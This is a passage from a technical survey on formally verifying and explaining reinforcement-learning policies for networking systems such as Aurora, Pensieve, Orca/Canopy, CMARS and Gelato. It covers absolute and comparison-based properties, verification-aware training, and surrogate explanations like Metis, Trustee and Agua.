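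Amir and colleagues used this method to prove rule 4 for Aurora at *k* = 5, which took about four and a half hours. They also report proving rule 2 at *k* = 2 in a few seconds. But whiRL had found rule 2 violated at *k* = 2 by a state that follows itself with a negative output, and the new query should have found that state too. The two results can't both be true of the same network and the same ranges. Amir and colleagues say the older tool could not verify the rule, and do not explain the discrepancy. The networks may have come from different training runs, or the ranges may have differed, since the newer definition has ε where the older one has 0.01. Until someone settles this, I would not rely on either result for a newly trained copy of Aurora.

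whiRL 2.0 can also drop inputs that seem irrelevant to a rule, by letting them take any value. A proof that succeeds this way still covers the original system, but a counterexample may be spurious, so the tool then goes back to the full query.

For Pensieve, Amir and colleagues let the number of remaining chunks take any value, so one proof would cover every point in a video. They fixed the buffer at 4 seconds and considered download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Under these assumptions, they proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve doesn't give the highest bitrate the highest score. This property is weaker than the rule tested earlier with whiRL, which treated any choice above the lowest bitrate as a failure. Kazak and colleagues had already found single decisions in which Pensieve chose a bitrate above the lowest when the buffer was almost empty and downloads were slow. Allowing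 for differences between the trained networks, these results suggest that Pensieve is cautious on bad connections, but less cautious than an operator might want.

In another check, the inputs for processor and memory use were dropped, meaning they could take any value, and the queue held five identical jobs. The solver proved that DeepRM then always gives "schedule the second job" a higher probability than "wait", so waiting is never the most probable choice, even when the cluster has no free processors or memory. Operators can easily read the amount of free capacity, and they would surely assume that a scheduler takes it into account. An engineer who tested a few full clusters might have found what looked like isolated mistakes, but the proof covers every level of processor and memory use with such a queue.

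### A readable feature still needs a threshold

An operator who understands a feature may still not know what number to put in the rule. Eliyahu and colleagues had this difficulty with the limit of 1.01 on Aurora's latency ratio, described earlier. Kazak and colleagues had the same difficulty with Pensieve, where one of their rules applies when the buffer is "quite full", which they define as more than *X*% without giving a value for *X*.

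A threshold is much easier to justify when something about the system changes at that number. Four seconds is a natural threshold for Pensieve's download times because a chunk plays for 4 seconds, so the buffer grows if chunks arrive faster than that and shrinks if they arrive more slowly. A sending ratio of 1 is also natural, since it means every packet arrived. By contrast, nothing in particular happens when the latency ratio goes from 1.01 to 1.02.

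An engineer can run the query with many constants and see where the answer changes. Amir and colleagues automated this in whiRL 2.0. The engineer fixes the output of interest and marks an input, and the tool runs a binary search for the point where the solver's answer switches from "violation found" to "proved". For Aurora under heavy loss, the engineer picks an upper limit for the sending ratio, and the tool searches for a lower limit above which Aurora always slows down.

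The published search for this limit is rather coarse, because it stops once it has located the limit to within 1. At the low end, that is the difference between losing no packets and losing half of them. An engineer could easily make the search finer. A similar search, which bounds how sharply Aurora can slow down in excellent conditions, lets the user set the precision.

Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the searches unexpectedly showed that the copies failed under loss in different conditions. In some copies, the failures depended on how much the loss varied, and occurred only when the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, they depended on the absolute level of the ratios. A threshold found for one copy may therefore be wrong for another, even when the two earn similar rewards.

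This kind of search replaces a guess about the policy with a fact, but it can't determine what the policy ought to do. If operators find that Aurora reliably slows down only above some level of loss, someone still has to decide whether that level is acceptable. That decision requires information from outside the network, such as how much loss a video call can tolerate or what delay the operator has promised customers.

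### What readable inputs might cost

A policy with readable inputs might perform worse, because designers transform inputs for a reason, and the large comparison of training choices described earlier found input normalisation crucial. But operators can write rules in the original units without giving up scaling by fixed constants, because an engineer can fold that scaling into the network's first layer after training. Amir and colleagues' version of Pensieve, for example, divides the buffer by 10 seconds, so a buffer of 4 seconds enters the network as 0.4, but an operator could still write a rule for a buffer of 4 seconds.

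Readable inputs may have a drawback when they replace transformations that discard information or mix quantities, such as Aurora's ratios. Custard, an earlier controller by the group that designed Aurora, received past throughputs, sending rates and loss rates, as well as latency information. Kazak and colleagues could therefore write a query that allowed any latency from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and they found no state in which Custard would stay stuck at a steady rate with no loss. A rule about latency in milliseconds is much more natural for Custard than for Aurora. But Aurora's designers chose ratios so that the policy would carry over to unfamiliar links, and a policy that receives milliseconds might not do this as well.

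Comparing Custard with Aurora wouldn't show whether latency ratios help a controller handle unfamiliar links, because the two differ in other ways, such as Custard's use of its own past rewards as input. A better test would train one controller twice on the same links, with the same reward and network size, using latency in milliseconds the first time and latency ratios the second. Both versions would then run on links much faster and slower than those in training. If they did equally well on familiar links and the version with ratios did better on unfamiliar ones, the ratios would be useful, and the size of the gap would measure how much performance a designer gives up by choosing readable latency. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend verification-aware inputs without running such a test, so they base their argument on how these inputs help the verifier.

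A designer may be able to use ratios inside the policy and still write queries in terms operators can read, by including in the query the calculation that produces the ratios, as described in the previous section. This keeps any advantage the ratios have, but some proofs will fail because the bounds on a ratio are loose.

### Training a policy to obey a readable rule

More training didn't fix the rule violations in Eliyahu and colleagues' experiments. They checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. Rules 1 and 4 already held after the first, and rules 2 and 3 never held. With Pensieve, too, the rules that held at the end had held from very early on. The reward in both systems punishes certain outcomes severely, and the policies seem to learn about those outcomes quickly but never about others.

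*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) makes the rule part of the reward. The system, later renamed *Canopy*, builds on Orca, a learned congestion controller that works alongside the hand-designed controller CUBIC. CUBIC computes a *congestion window*, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and Orca's network periodically multiplies it by 2²ᵃ, where the network's output *a* lies between −1 and 1. Orca can therefore set the window anywhere from a quarter of CUBIC's value to four times that value.

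Orca can behave badly even though its inputs, which include throughput, loss rate and queuing delay (the time packets spend waiting in buffers), are readable. On one test link, the delay was low and CUBIC computed a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50, which left most of the link idle. On another, adding random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay made Orca send less than it should have.

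Yang and colleagues wrote a performance property and a robustness property. Under the performance property, the window must not grow if the normalised queuing delay has stayed between 0.75 and 1 over the last few steps, and must not shrink if the delay has stayed between 0 and 0.25. Under the robustness property, changing the measured delay by up to 5% must not change the window by more than 1%. These thresholds are as open to question as Aurora's. Because the delay is normalised, an operator would need to know the normalisation constants to convert 0.75 to milliseconds.

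At every training step, a verifier takes the whole range of delays that a property covers and computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. A plain yes or no would give the policy little to learn from, because early in training the answer is nearly always no. The verifier therefore returns the share of the output range that the property allows. For example, if the window must not grow and the computed change runs from −6 to +2, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The total reward is

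(1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × the verifier's score,

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments. The score is smoother than a yes or no but has a flat spot. If the entire output range breaks the rule, the score is 0 whether the policy misses by a little or a lot.

Yang and colleagues ran Orca and C3 on 22 recorded or constructed bandwidth patterns. At each step, they divided the range of delays into 50 slices and counted how many the verifier could certify.

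| Rule | Slices certified, Orca | Slices certified, C3 | Steps with all 50 slices certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: don't enlarge the window | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: don't shrink the window | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

The verifier certified the robustness property for all 50 slices on 44% to 70% of steps with a separately trained C3 model, and on fewer than 5% of steps with Orca.

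These figures are a clear improvement, but they fall well short of proving that the controller follows its rules. The verifier could not certify the rule about high delay on a third or more of the steps. The controller may still follow the rule on some of those steps, since the computed range is wider than the true one. The certificates are also narrow, because the verifier varies only the delay and keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values just measured. A certificate therefore does not cover the same delay with a different loss rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training pushes the policy towards satisfying the property but does not guarantee it.

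Following the rules did not seem to hurt performance. C3 used about as much of the available bandwidth as Orca, and its 95th-percentile delays were 7% to 38% lower on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. But both systems receive the same inputs, so the comparison shows only that a policy can follow a readable rule with little or no loss of performance. It does not show how using readable inputs would affect performance.

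Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, have since tested Canopy and Orca independently, using a second learned policy that tries to make the controller fail. When this adversary could distort the measured minimum round-trip time by up to 50%, Canopy lost 3% of its bandwidth utilisation and Orca lost 8%, while the hand-designed controllers Vegas and BBR lost 10% and 15%. When the adversary instead varied the link's bandwidth, Canopy lost 7%, Orca 12% and CUBIC 19%. These results fit the idea that training against properties makes a controller more robust, but the tests measured only utilisation, not whether Canopy satisfied the properties it was trained against. An adversary that learns by trial and error may also miss a worst case that a verifier would catch.

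Chen and colleagues also improved Orca without a written rule, by retraining it on the adversary's bandwidth patterns. Its utilisation under attack rose from 85.49% to 91.66% with no increase in queuing delay, and its performance on ordinary links changed by less than 1%. This may be the simpler option for a designer who only wants a more robust controller, but it gives an operator no rule to check.

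## Stating properties as comparisons between two inputs

Many of the rules so far contain a number that someone had to choose, such as 1.01 for Aurora's latency ratio or 0.75 for Canopy's normalised delay. Operators also have expectations that need no such number. For example, if a connection gets faster and nothing else changes, a video player should not switch to a worse picture. This rule compares two situations, so it doesn't need a threshold for what counts as fast.

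Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, present diffRL, a tool that checks such comparisons. They built it to cover more of a policy's behavior, not to deal with transformed inputs. They argue that earlier tools check a policy only around points chosen by an expert, and that choosing them is hard in reinforcement learning because nobody has a list of correct actions. They call all the earlier queries *point properties*, which is a little unfair, since Eliyahu and colleagues' rules for Aurora covered narrow ranges and Dethise and colleagues' query about Pensieve's 1,200-kilobit option left most inputs free. But each of those queries specified a particular decision in advance, while a comparison fixes neither the starting input nor the starting decision.

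### The general formula

Let π(*x*) be the action that the policy chooses on input *x*. The user gives an operating range *X*, with a lower and an upper limit for every input, and limits on a *slack* vector *s*, which is the change from the first input to the second. The property is that

for every *x* in *X* and every *s* within its limits, *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*,

where *f* compares the two actions and *d* is a tolerance. Writing *y* for the first action and *y*′ for the second, the two main cases are:

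- *Robustness*: every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and *f* = |*y* − *y*′|. Small measurement errors must not change the action by more than *d*.
- *Monotonicity*: one input may rise by up to ε while the others stay the same. If the action should rise with that input, *f* = *y* − *y*′, so the second action may be lower than the first by at most *d*.

(The paper's general definition of monotonicity prints *y*′ − *y*, which would limit rises instead of falls. Its Aurora experiment uses *y* − *y*′.)

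With the same formula, a user can let packet loss and latency rise together and require a congestion controller not to speed up. The second copy can also be a different policy, such as a trusted baseline. The solver then searches for situations where the two policies' outputs differ sharply.

### Two copies of the network

diffRL gives the solver two copies of the same network. The first receives *x*, the second receives *x* + *s*, and the solver may choose both *x* and *s*. If the network outputs a single number, as Aurora does, the solver can compare the outputs directly.

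Pensieve is harder because it picks the action with the highest of six scores, and which one that will be isn't known in advance. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) encodes the choice of the highest score in the query itself, using binary variables in Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Solving the query took 0.87 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but hours for wider ones.

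diffRL instead lists every pair of actions that would break the property and writes one query for each. For the rule that higher throughput must not lower Pensieve's bitrate, one query asks whether any *x* and *s* make 1,850 the top choice in the first copy and 300 the top choice in the second. With both choices fixed, the condition is just a list of linear inequalities between scores. The property holds exactly when none of the queries has a solution, so splitting it up loses nothing.

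With a tolerance of three bitrate levels, verifying Pensieve takes six queries for a monotonicity property and 12 for a robustness property, which has to cover changes in both directions. The paper describes a violation as a change of more than three levels, but its list of pairs includes changes of exactly three, so the tool allows changes of one or two levels. This tolerance is loose enough to pass a policy that drops from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second when throughput improves, which most operators would call a fault.

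### What the solvers proved and refuted

The experiments used the solvers Marabou, Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes guaranteed output ranges and keeps dividing the input region into smaller pieces until it can decide the query. The slack limit ε was 0.01.

Zangooei and colleagues varied how much of the operating range each query covered. "60% coverage" means the middle 60% of each input's range. If all 25 of Pensieve's inputs vary, that is about three millionths of the volume of the whole input space, and 80% coverage is about 0.4%. Queries at 60% coverage also leave out the lowest fifth of the buffer level's range, even though one of the properties is meant to protect players whose buffers are nearly empty.

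That property, *rebuffering avoidance*, is that a fuller buffer should not lead to a lower bitrate. The table shows Zangooei and colleagues' end-of-training results for this property and for robustness on two versions of Pensieve.

| Neurons per layer | Coverage | Rebuffering avoidance: proved / refuted / timed out | Robustness: proved / refuted / timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80% | 3 / 1 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 4 |
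| 128 | 100% | 2 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 2 / 6 |
| 64 | 80% | 2 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 8 |

A single refuted query makes the whole property false, so both networks fail both properties even though the solvers proved many of the queries.

The version with 64 neurons per layer has about 27,000 parameters instead of 103,000 and earned nearly the same reward throughout training. On the throughput rule, it had about 45% fewer timeouts. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that smaller networks are easier to verify. This is probably true in general, but the table shows that at 80% coverage the smaller network had more timeouts on both properties.

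The researchers also checked copies of the network saved at six points in training. For the larger Pensieve, violations of the throughput rule were common early on and became rarer, though a few remained at the end. A solver proved some queries for one saved copy that a later copy violated, so a proof for one copy doesn't cover the next. The absolute rules that Eliyahu and colleagues tracked were much more stable.

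CMARS, the second system, divides a mobile network's radio capacity among *slices*, which are groups of users with the same service agreement. It has 19 inputs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and chooses among 15 or 30 allocation levels. One monotonicity property says that a slice's allocation should not rise when other slices' demand rises. Another says that it should not fall when the slice's own signal gets worse. The tolerance is about half the available levels. Gurobi's results for three of the four networks were:

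| Network | Other slices' demand: proved / refuted / timed out | Signal quality: proved / refuted / timed out | Robustness: proved / refuted / timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 levels | 21 / 7 / 0 | 21 / 7 / 0 | 42 / 14 / 0 |
| 2 layers, 30 levels | 104 / 1 / 0 | 104 / 1 / 0 | 208 / 2 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 30 levels | 94 / 1 / 10 | 94 / 1 / 10 | 189 / 4 / 17 |

The two-layer network with 30 levels fails few queries, but one violation is severe. In a lightly loaded network with few active devices, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 moves the allocation from 3 units to 29. All the failures in that row may come from this one jump, which would leave an engineer a single fault to fix. Robustness permits every input change that monotonicity permits, so with the same ε and *d*, any violation of a monotonicity property also violates robustness. Only two robustness queries failed. One is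 the jump from 3 to 29, and the other is almost certainly the same jump in reverse. If so, the two monotonicity failures must also come from that jump.

The two-layer network with 15 levels also has faults in busier conditions. With queues about half full and many devices active, a small change in the input cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. Adding a third layer made this version worse. Marabou appears to have refuted 41 of that network's 56 robustness queries, compared with 24 for Gurobi.

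No solver was best on every network. Gurobi was the only one to settle every query for both two-layer CMARS networks, but Marabou found more violations in the three-layer network with 15 levels. Marabou could not run on Pensieve because it doesn't support the way that network splits its inputs into groups. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one of the two remaining solvers.

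Zangooei and colleagues used a ReLU version of Aurora with a history of three intervals, which gives nine inputs. The monotonicity properties require that Aurora not switch from speeding up to slowing down when a larger share of packets arrives or when the latency ratio falls. Aurora's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, from which the system draws the action. A violation requires the mean to go from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. At those limits, the chance of drawing a speed-up on the first input and a slowdown on the second is 48% by the paper's formula, although its text gives about 40%. If the mean stayed at 0.25 for both draws, the chance would be 21%, so a borderline violation roughly doubles it.

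All three solvers proved all three Aurora properties at 70% coverage. At 100%, Gurobi refuted all three and the other solvers timed out. The proofs cover about 4% of the volume and probably miss the part an operator cares about most, because on a healthy connection the latency ratio is close to 1 and nearly every packet arrives. Both values lie at the ends of their ranges, outside the middle 70%.

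### Comparisons after a transformation

Monotonicity survives many input transformations that an absolute rule does not. Suppose a strictly increasing function *t* turns throughput *x* into the network's input *z* = *t*(*x*). If the network never lowers the bitrate as *z* rises, the running system never lowers it as throughput rises, because *z* rises whenever *x* does. This property can be stated without converting a threshold from megabits per second. Zangooei and colleagues don't propose comparisons as a way to handle transformed inputs.

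The engineer doesn't need to know *t* exactly to state a comparison. Without a normaliser's mean and standard deviation, the engineer can't translate a rule about connections below 1 megabit per second, but can still translate the rule that more throughput must not mean a lower bitrate. This is because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one can't reverse the order of two throughputs. The engineer only needs limits for *z* wide enough to include every value the system will produce.

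Ratios can also preserve the direction of a change. As long as the minimum latency on a path stays the same, Aurora's latency ratio rises exactly when latency does. An operator can therefore require that a rise in latency not make Aurora speed up, even though they can't require that it never speed up when latency is above 150 milliseconds.

If *t* always decreases, it reverses the rule, so the engineer must at least know whether *t* increases or decreases. This is easy to get wrong with Aurora. The Aurora paper defines the sending ratio as packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, but the diffRL paper describes the input as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent. A rise means more loss under the first definition and less loss under the second, so an engineer who confused them would verify the opposite of the intended rule.

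The size of a change is not preserved in the same way. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of throughput, adding 0.1 to *z* multiplies throughput by 10⁰·¹, a rise of about 26% whatever the starting value, so 1 megabit per second becomes 1.26 and 100 becomes 126. If *z* is instead normalised using a standard deviation of 2 megabits per second, adding 0.1 always raises throughput by 0.2 megabits per second. With a quantile transformation, adding 0.1 raises throughput above that of another 10% of the training data.

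This does not matter for monotonicity with no tolerance. Any large rise is a series of small ones, so if no small rise ever lowers the action, no large rise does either. The 2023 paper defined monotonicity without a tolerance. A tolerance breaks the argument because the permitted drops can add up. In the Pensieve experiments, each rise of 0.01 may lower the bitrate by two levels without counting as a violation, so three such rises could take the bitrate from 4,300 to 300. If the input were the base-10 logarithm of throughput, those three rises together would be an increase in throughput of only 7%. An engineer who uses a tolerance therefore still has to set thresholds, because ε and *d* must be chosen with the transformation in mind.

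A fixed slack in a logarithm suits measurement errors proportional to the measurement, but not errors of a fixed size. Suppose throughput ranges from 1 to 10 megabits per second and readings can be too high by up to 1. In base-10 logarithms, that error is 0.301 at the bottom of the range and 0.041 at the top. Using 0.301 everywhere is sound, but it requires the policy to tolerate a reading of 20 on a 10-megabit connection. The engineer can divide the range and use a different slack in each part, or include the logarithm in front of both copies of the network.

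These comparisons assume that the quantity being changed feeds only one input. Object size in RL-Cache feeds three features, so a comparison has to change all three together. Even the throughput rule for Pensieve has this problem, because it raises throughput while leaving download times fixed, which is impossible for a chunk of fixed size. Numbered categories are a different problem, because going from 1 for wired to 2 for Wi-Fi does not increase any quantity.

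These comparisons are hard to interpret when the inputs are a learned embedding. No one expects the bitrate to rise or fall with the seventh coordinate, because that coordinate's sign and meaning are arbitrary. A verifier can still run a robustness query, but a slack of 0.01 in every coordinate corresponds to no known change in network conditions. Pensieve computes an embedding for each of its six groups of inputs, but diffRL avoids the problem because those embeddings are inside the neural network it verifies, and its properties refer to the inputs from which they are computed.

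### Faults that comparisons miss

A player that always chose 300 kilobits per second would satisfy all three Pensieve properties, and so would one that always chose 4,300 and stalled constantly. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the properties only as safety checks on policies that already earn good rewards. But a policy with a good average reward can still act badly in a rare state. If Aurora kept slowing down on every clear path, as some copies seem to, comparing any two such paths wouldn't reveal the problem, because the action would have the same sign on both.

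A comparison therefore can't express an absolute limit, such as never choosing 4,300 with less than 4 seconds of buffered video. The general formula can if *f* ignores the second action and *X* is restricted to nearly empty buffers, but the query is then an ordinary property, and someone has to translate "4 seconds" into the network's inputs. Comparing the policy with a trusted baseline would catch some violations of such limits without a threshold, provided the baseline behaves well in the relevant situations.

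Monotonicity also requires actions that have an order. Bitrates, sending rates and resource blocks have one, but the jobs a scheduler chooses between do not, and Zangooei and colleagues leave such policies to future work. They also assume that a policy with a fixed set of choices always takes the one with the highest score. If Pensieve draws its choice at random, the player may pick a lower bitrate after the connection improves, even if the solver proved the policy monotonic under that assumption.

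## Explaining a trained policy in human concepts

The comparisons in the previous section don't help much with learned embeddings, but an engineer can keep the policy's inputs unchanged and train a second model, a *surrogate*, to imitate the policy using concepts people understand. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, the share of tested inputs on which its output matches the policy's.

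In principle, a surrogate can explain a policy in human terms however the policy's inputs were transformed, because the surrogate doesn't have to receive the same inputs. An engineer could run RL-Cache on recorded requests, note which objects it admits, and train a surrogate to predict those decisions from size in bytes and seconds since the last request, without knowing the bin edges. But the surrogate only imitates the policy, and may differ from it in the situations operators care about.

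### Decision trees

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a tool that turns a policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Metis's designers chose trees partly because network engineers already write rules in this form. The questions in the top layers of Pensieve's tree are about the last bitrate, the previous throughput, the buffer and the last download time.

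The simplest way to train such a tree is to fit it to a recording of the policy's decisions. But the tree makes a few choices that the policy wouldn't, and these soon lead to situations that the recording doesn't contain. Metis therefore lets the policy take over wherever the tree has diverged from it, records the policy's decisions there, and retrains the tree. It repeats this until the tree stays close to the policy.

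Some mistakes also cost more than others. A huge chunk requested with an almost empty buffer causes a long stall, while a slightly large chunk requested with a moderate buffer hardly matters. Metis samples each recorded situation *s* in proportion to

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the policy can expect from *s* onwards, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first, and the minimum is over all actions. If the expected total is 50 and the worst action would reduce it to 10, the situation appears 20 times as often in the training data as one where the worst action would reduce it to 48.

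The tree for Pensieve can have up to 1,000 leaves, or endpoints. Pruning it to 200 reduces performance by less than 0.6%. Few people could keep 200 leaves in mind, but a computer can check them easily. If each question in the tree tests one feature, each leaf covers a box of situations, defined by a range for each feature. A computer can then check a rule made of ranges by comparing its precondition with the 200 boxes.

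Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee to help operators decide whether to distrust a model. It takes any trained model and its training data, and produces a decision tree and a report. Trees trained on different samples can differ, so Trustee trains several and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. An operator can then check whether the model relies on a shortcut, relies on a coincidental pattern in the training data, or fails on data unlike the training data. Jacobs and colleagues show how to detect each of these faults in published network-security models. They point out that any one of them proves a model untrustworthy, but that a model may still be untrustworthy if the operator finds none.

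Even a pruned tree can be hard to read. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) ran Trustee on Gelato, a learned policy that chooses video quality for live television on the streaming platform Puffer. Pruning reduced the tree from 195 decision nodes to 61. To find out why Gelato had picked a low bitrate while the buffer was recovering, they traced a path through seven nodes, whose conditions included "buffer at most 0.91", "chunk size at most 0.05" and "past quality at most 0.66".

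These thresholds don't seem to be in human units. Patel and colleagues elsewhere list maximum values of 15 seconds for the buffer, 3 megabits for a chunk and 25 decibels for picture quality. If each threshold is a fraction of the maximum, the three conditions mean a buffer of at most 13.65 seconds, a chunk of at most 0.15 megabits and a quality of at most 16.5 decibels. A tree trained on a policy's transformed inputs has to be translated into human units, just as the policy does.

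### How Agua builds an explanation

Agua explains the same low bitrate mainly by the *concept* "Extreme Network Degradation". A concept is a named pattern that can involve several measurements over time.

To choose the concepts, an engineer gives a large language model a survey paper on the field and asks it for the key concepts behind each possible output. The concepts should relate to the policy, be recognisable from its inputs, cover its range of outputs and overlap as little as possible. To reduce overlap, Agua turns each concept's description into a vector with a text-embedding model and removes any concept whose vector is too similar to that of one already kept. An operator can then edit the list. The final lists have 16 concepts for video streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for attack detection. The attack-detection list needed little editing, but the video list needed additions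 and the congestion-control list needed filtering and adjustment.

The language model then describes a few thousand of the policy's inputs in words by filling in a template. The template has blanks for how the network, the buffer and the viewer's experience changed at the beginning, middle and end of the recent history.

In the paper's example, measured throughput is 3.000 megabits per second at all ten steps, and the language model describes it as stable. But 3 is the listed maximum for that feature, and dividing the chunk sizes by the transmission times gives rates between 6.4 and 12.2 megabits per second. The feature is apparently clipped, and the real rate rose by about two thirds between the first two steps. The description mentions minor fluctuations in transmission time but still concludes that the network was stable. Clipping can therefore mislead the language model just as it would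 mislead an operator.

Next, Agua turns each description into a vector and measures its similarity to each concept's vector. It labels a similarity below 0.2 as low, one between 0.2 and 0.6 as medium, and anything higher as high. These labels are the training data for the surrogate, which has two parts:

- A small neural network, δ, takes the policy's own embedding of the input, *h*(*x*), and predicts the label for every concept. For video streaming its output is 48 numbers, a probability for each of three levels of 16 concepts.
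- A linear layer turns those numbers into the policy's outputs, *y* = *W*ᵀδ(*h*(*x*)) + *b*. A penalty on large weights encourages it to rely on few concepts.

The policy's weights stay fixed throughout, and Agua doesn't need the language model once the surrogate is trained.

Because the last layer is linear, each concept's contribution to an output is its weight times its score. Suppose the output for a low bitrate is 2 times the probability of severe network degradation minus the probability of a stable buffer. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the contributions are 1.8 and −0.3.

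Agua passes the contributions through a softmax for its charts and scales the results to sum to the probability of the chosen output. If that probability is 0.8, the chart shows 0.71 for network degradation and 0.09 for the stable buffer. The ranking is correct, but an operator could easily conclude that the stable buffer counted slightly in favour of the low bitrate, when it counted against that choice.

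### Results on three systems

Patel and colleagues compared Agua with Trustee on Gelato, Aurora and LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. They tested Agua with two language models.

| System | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming (Gelato) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
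| Congestion control (Aurora) | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Attack detection (LUCID) | 99.1% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives Agua's fidelity as 93–99%. In *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier prototype only on Gelato. It reached 98% fidelity, compared with 94% for Trustee.

The gap on Aurora is probably smaller than it looks. This version of Aurora picks its rate change from a set of steps between half and double the current rate, and fidelity counts a neighbouring step as a complete miss. For numerical outputs, Jacobs and colleagues use R², which gives partial credit for near misses. Agua also has a big advantage because its surrogate starts from the policy's own embedding, while a tree starts from the inputs. But using the embedding leaves part of the surrogate as unreadable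 as the policy, so an operator can see how the concepts led to the output but not how the measurements led to the concepts.

The case studies show how operators can use the explanations. In Gelato's case, the time to send a 2-second chunk had recently risen from 1 second to 3 and then fallen to 2, which fits both "Extreme Network Degradation" and the weaker concept "Recent Network Improvement". A second explanation showed what would have favoured a medium bitrate, mainly moderate throughput and avoiding large changes in quality. Gelato seems to have given more weight to throughput than to the buffer, so a recovering buffer alone wasn't enough for a medium bitrate.

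Aurora's throughput swung widely even though the network was stable. Agua's explanations attributed the sharp cuts to "Rapidly Increasing Latency", and Patel and colleagues concluded that the policy had a distorted view of latency. They added average latency as an input, extended the history from 10 intervals to 15, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration in training. The new policy's throughput stayed close to the link's capacity. Because they made all four changes at once, we can't know which one fixed the problem. If it was the new input, the explanation helped them identify a quantity that Aurora's ratios had removed.

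They also compared the conditions Gelato met on Puffer in 2021 and 2024. A plot of throughput showed that conditions had changed, but not how. Concept labels showed that volatile throughput and rapidly emptying buffers had become more common. Retraining on only the kinds of recordings that were scarce in the old data gave better results than retraining on all the new data, which still gave worse results after 10 million steps.

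LUCID's explanation is harder to accept. Agua attributes LUCID's detection of SYN floods largely to "Payload Anomalies" and "Protocol Anomalies". A SYN flood sends huge numbers of connection requests without ever completing the connections. That is a protocol anomaly, but the packets normally carry no payload. LUCID may be reacting to the missing payload, or "Payload Anomalies" may be the wrong name for the concept. Even 100% fidelity wouldn't show which is true.

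### Whether the concepts have the right names

If someone swapped the names "Stable Buffer" and "Volatile Network Throughput" everywhere in a finished surrogate, its fidelity would still be exactly 98.3% because the arithmetic wouldn't change, but every explanation that mentions either concept would be wrong. Showing that the names are right therefore requires evidence other than fidelity.

Patel and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of 16 video-streaming inputs and compared them with the language model's. On average, a little over 72% of the five strongest concepts matched. When they had the language model describe the same input repeatedly, the overall top five concepts reappeared more than 80% of the time. These results are encouraging, but 16 inputs is a very small sample, and both comparisons rely on the text-embedding model to identify the concepts in a description. A text-embedding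 model might place "Increasing Packet Loss" and "Decreasing Packet Loss" close together because they share two of their three words, even though they are opposites.

The list of concepts may also omit something important. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026) object in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua assumes its concepts cover all of the model's reasoning and gives operators no way to check. If a policy relied on an unlisted pattern, its explanations could still look plausible.

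They propose a measure of coverage called completeness. Each concept becomes a direction in the space of the model's internal representations. They run 5,000 inputs through the model, project the resulting vectors onto the space spanned by the concept directions, and divide the variance of the projected vectors by the total variance of the original vectors. For example, if the vectors varied equally in three perpendicular directions and the concepts captured only one of them, completeness would be one third.

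The concept lists from *Agua* had a completeness of 13.3% for video streaming, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection. These figures are low, but they are roughly 25 to 40 times what the same number of random directions would cover. Each representation had 3,096 dimensions, so 8 random directions would cover only about 0.3% of the variance on average.

Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the number of dimensions, so they propose a second measure that keeps only the directions in which the representations vary most. The score is the largest share of the total variance they can keep while the concepts still cover practically all of that share. Congestion control scored about 76%, which they call substantial. The other two scored about 58% and 63%, which they call moderate, though the paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which scored which.

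We can probably learn very little about the concepts from these higher scores. Suppose the eight strongest directions hold 76% of the variance. Almost any eight vectors, once projected onto those directions, span the same eight-dimensional space, so eight random vectors would score as well as eight carefully chosen concepts. The score depends mainly on the number of concepts and how concentrated the representations are.

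The vectors may not come from the policies. Eliyahu and colleagues counted only 48 neurons in Aurora, too few for any layer to output 3,096 numbers. The vectors are the same size for all three systems, so they may come from something the systems share, such as the text-embedding model that Agua uses for its labels. If so, the measure shows how well the concepts cover the descriptions, not the policy's reasoning. Niedermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature that varies very little can still decide the outcome. Their objection to Agua is reasonable, but their figures don't establish how much the concept lists leave out.

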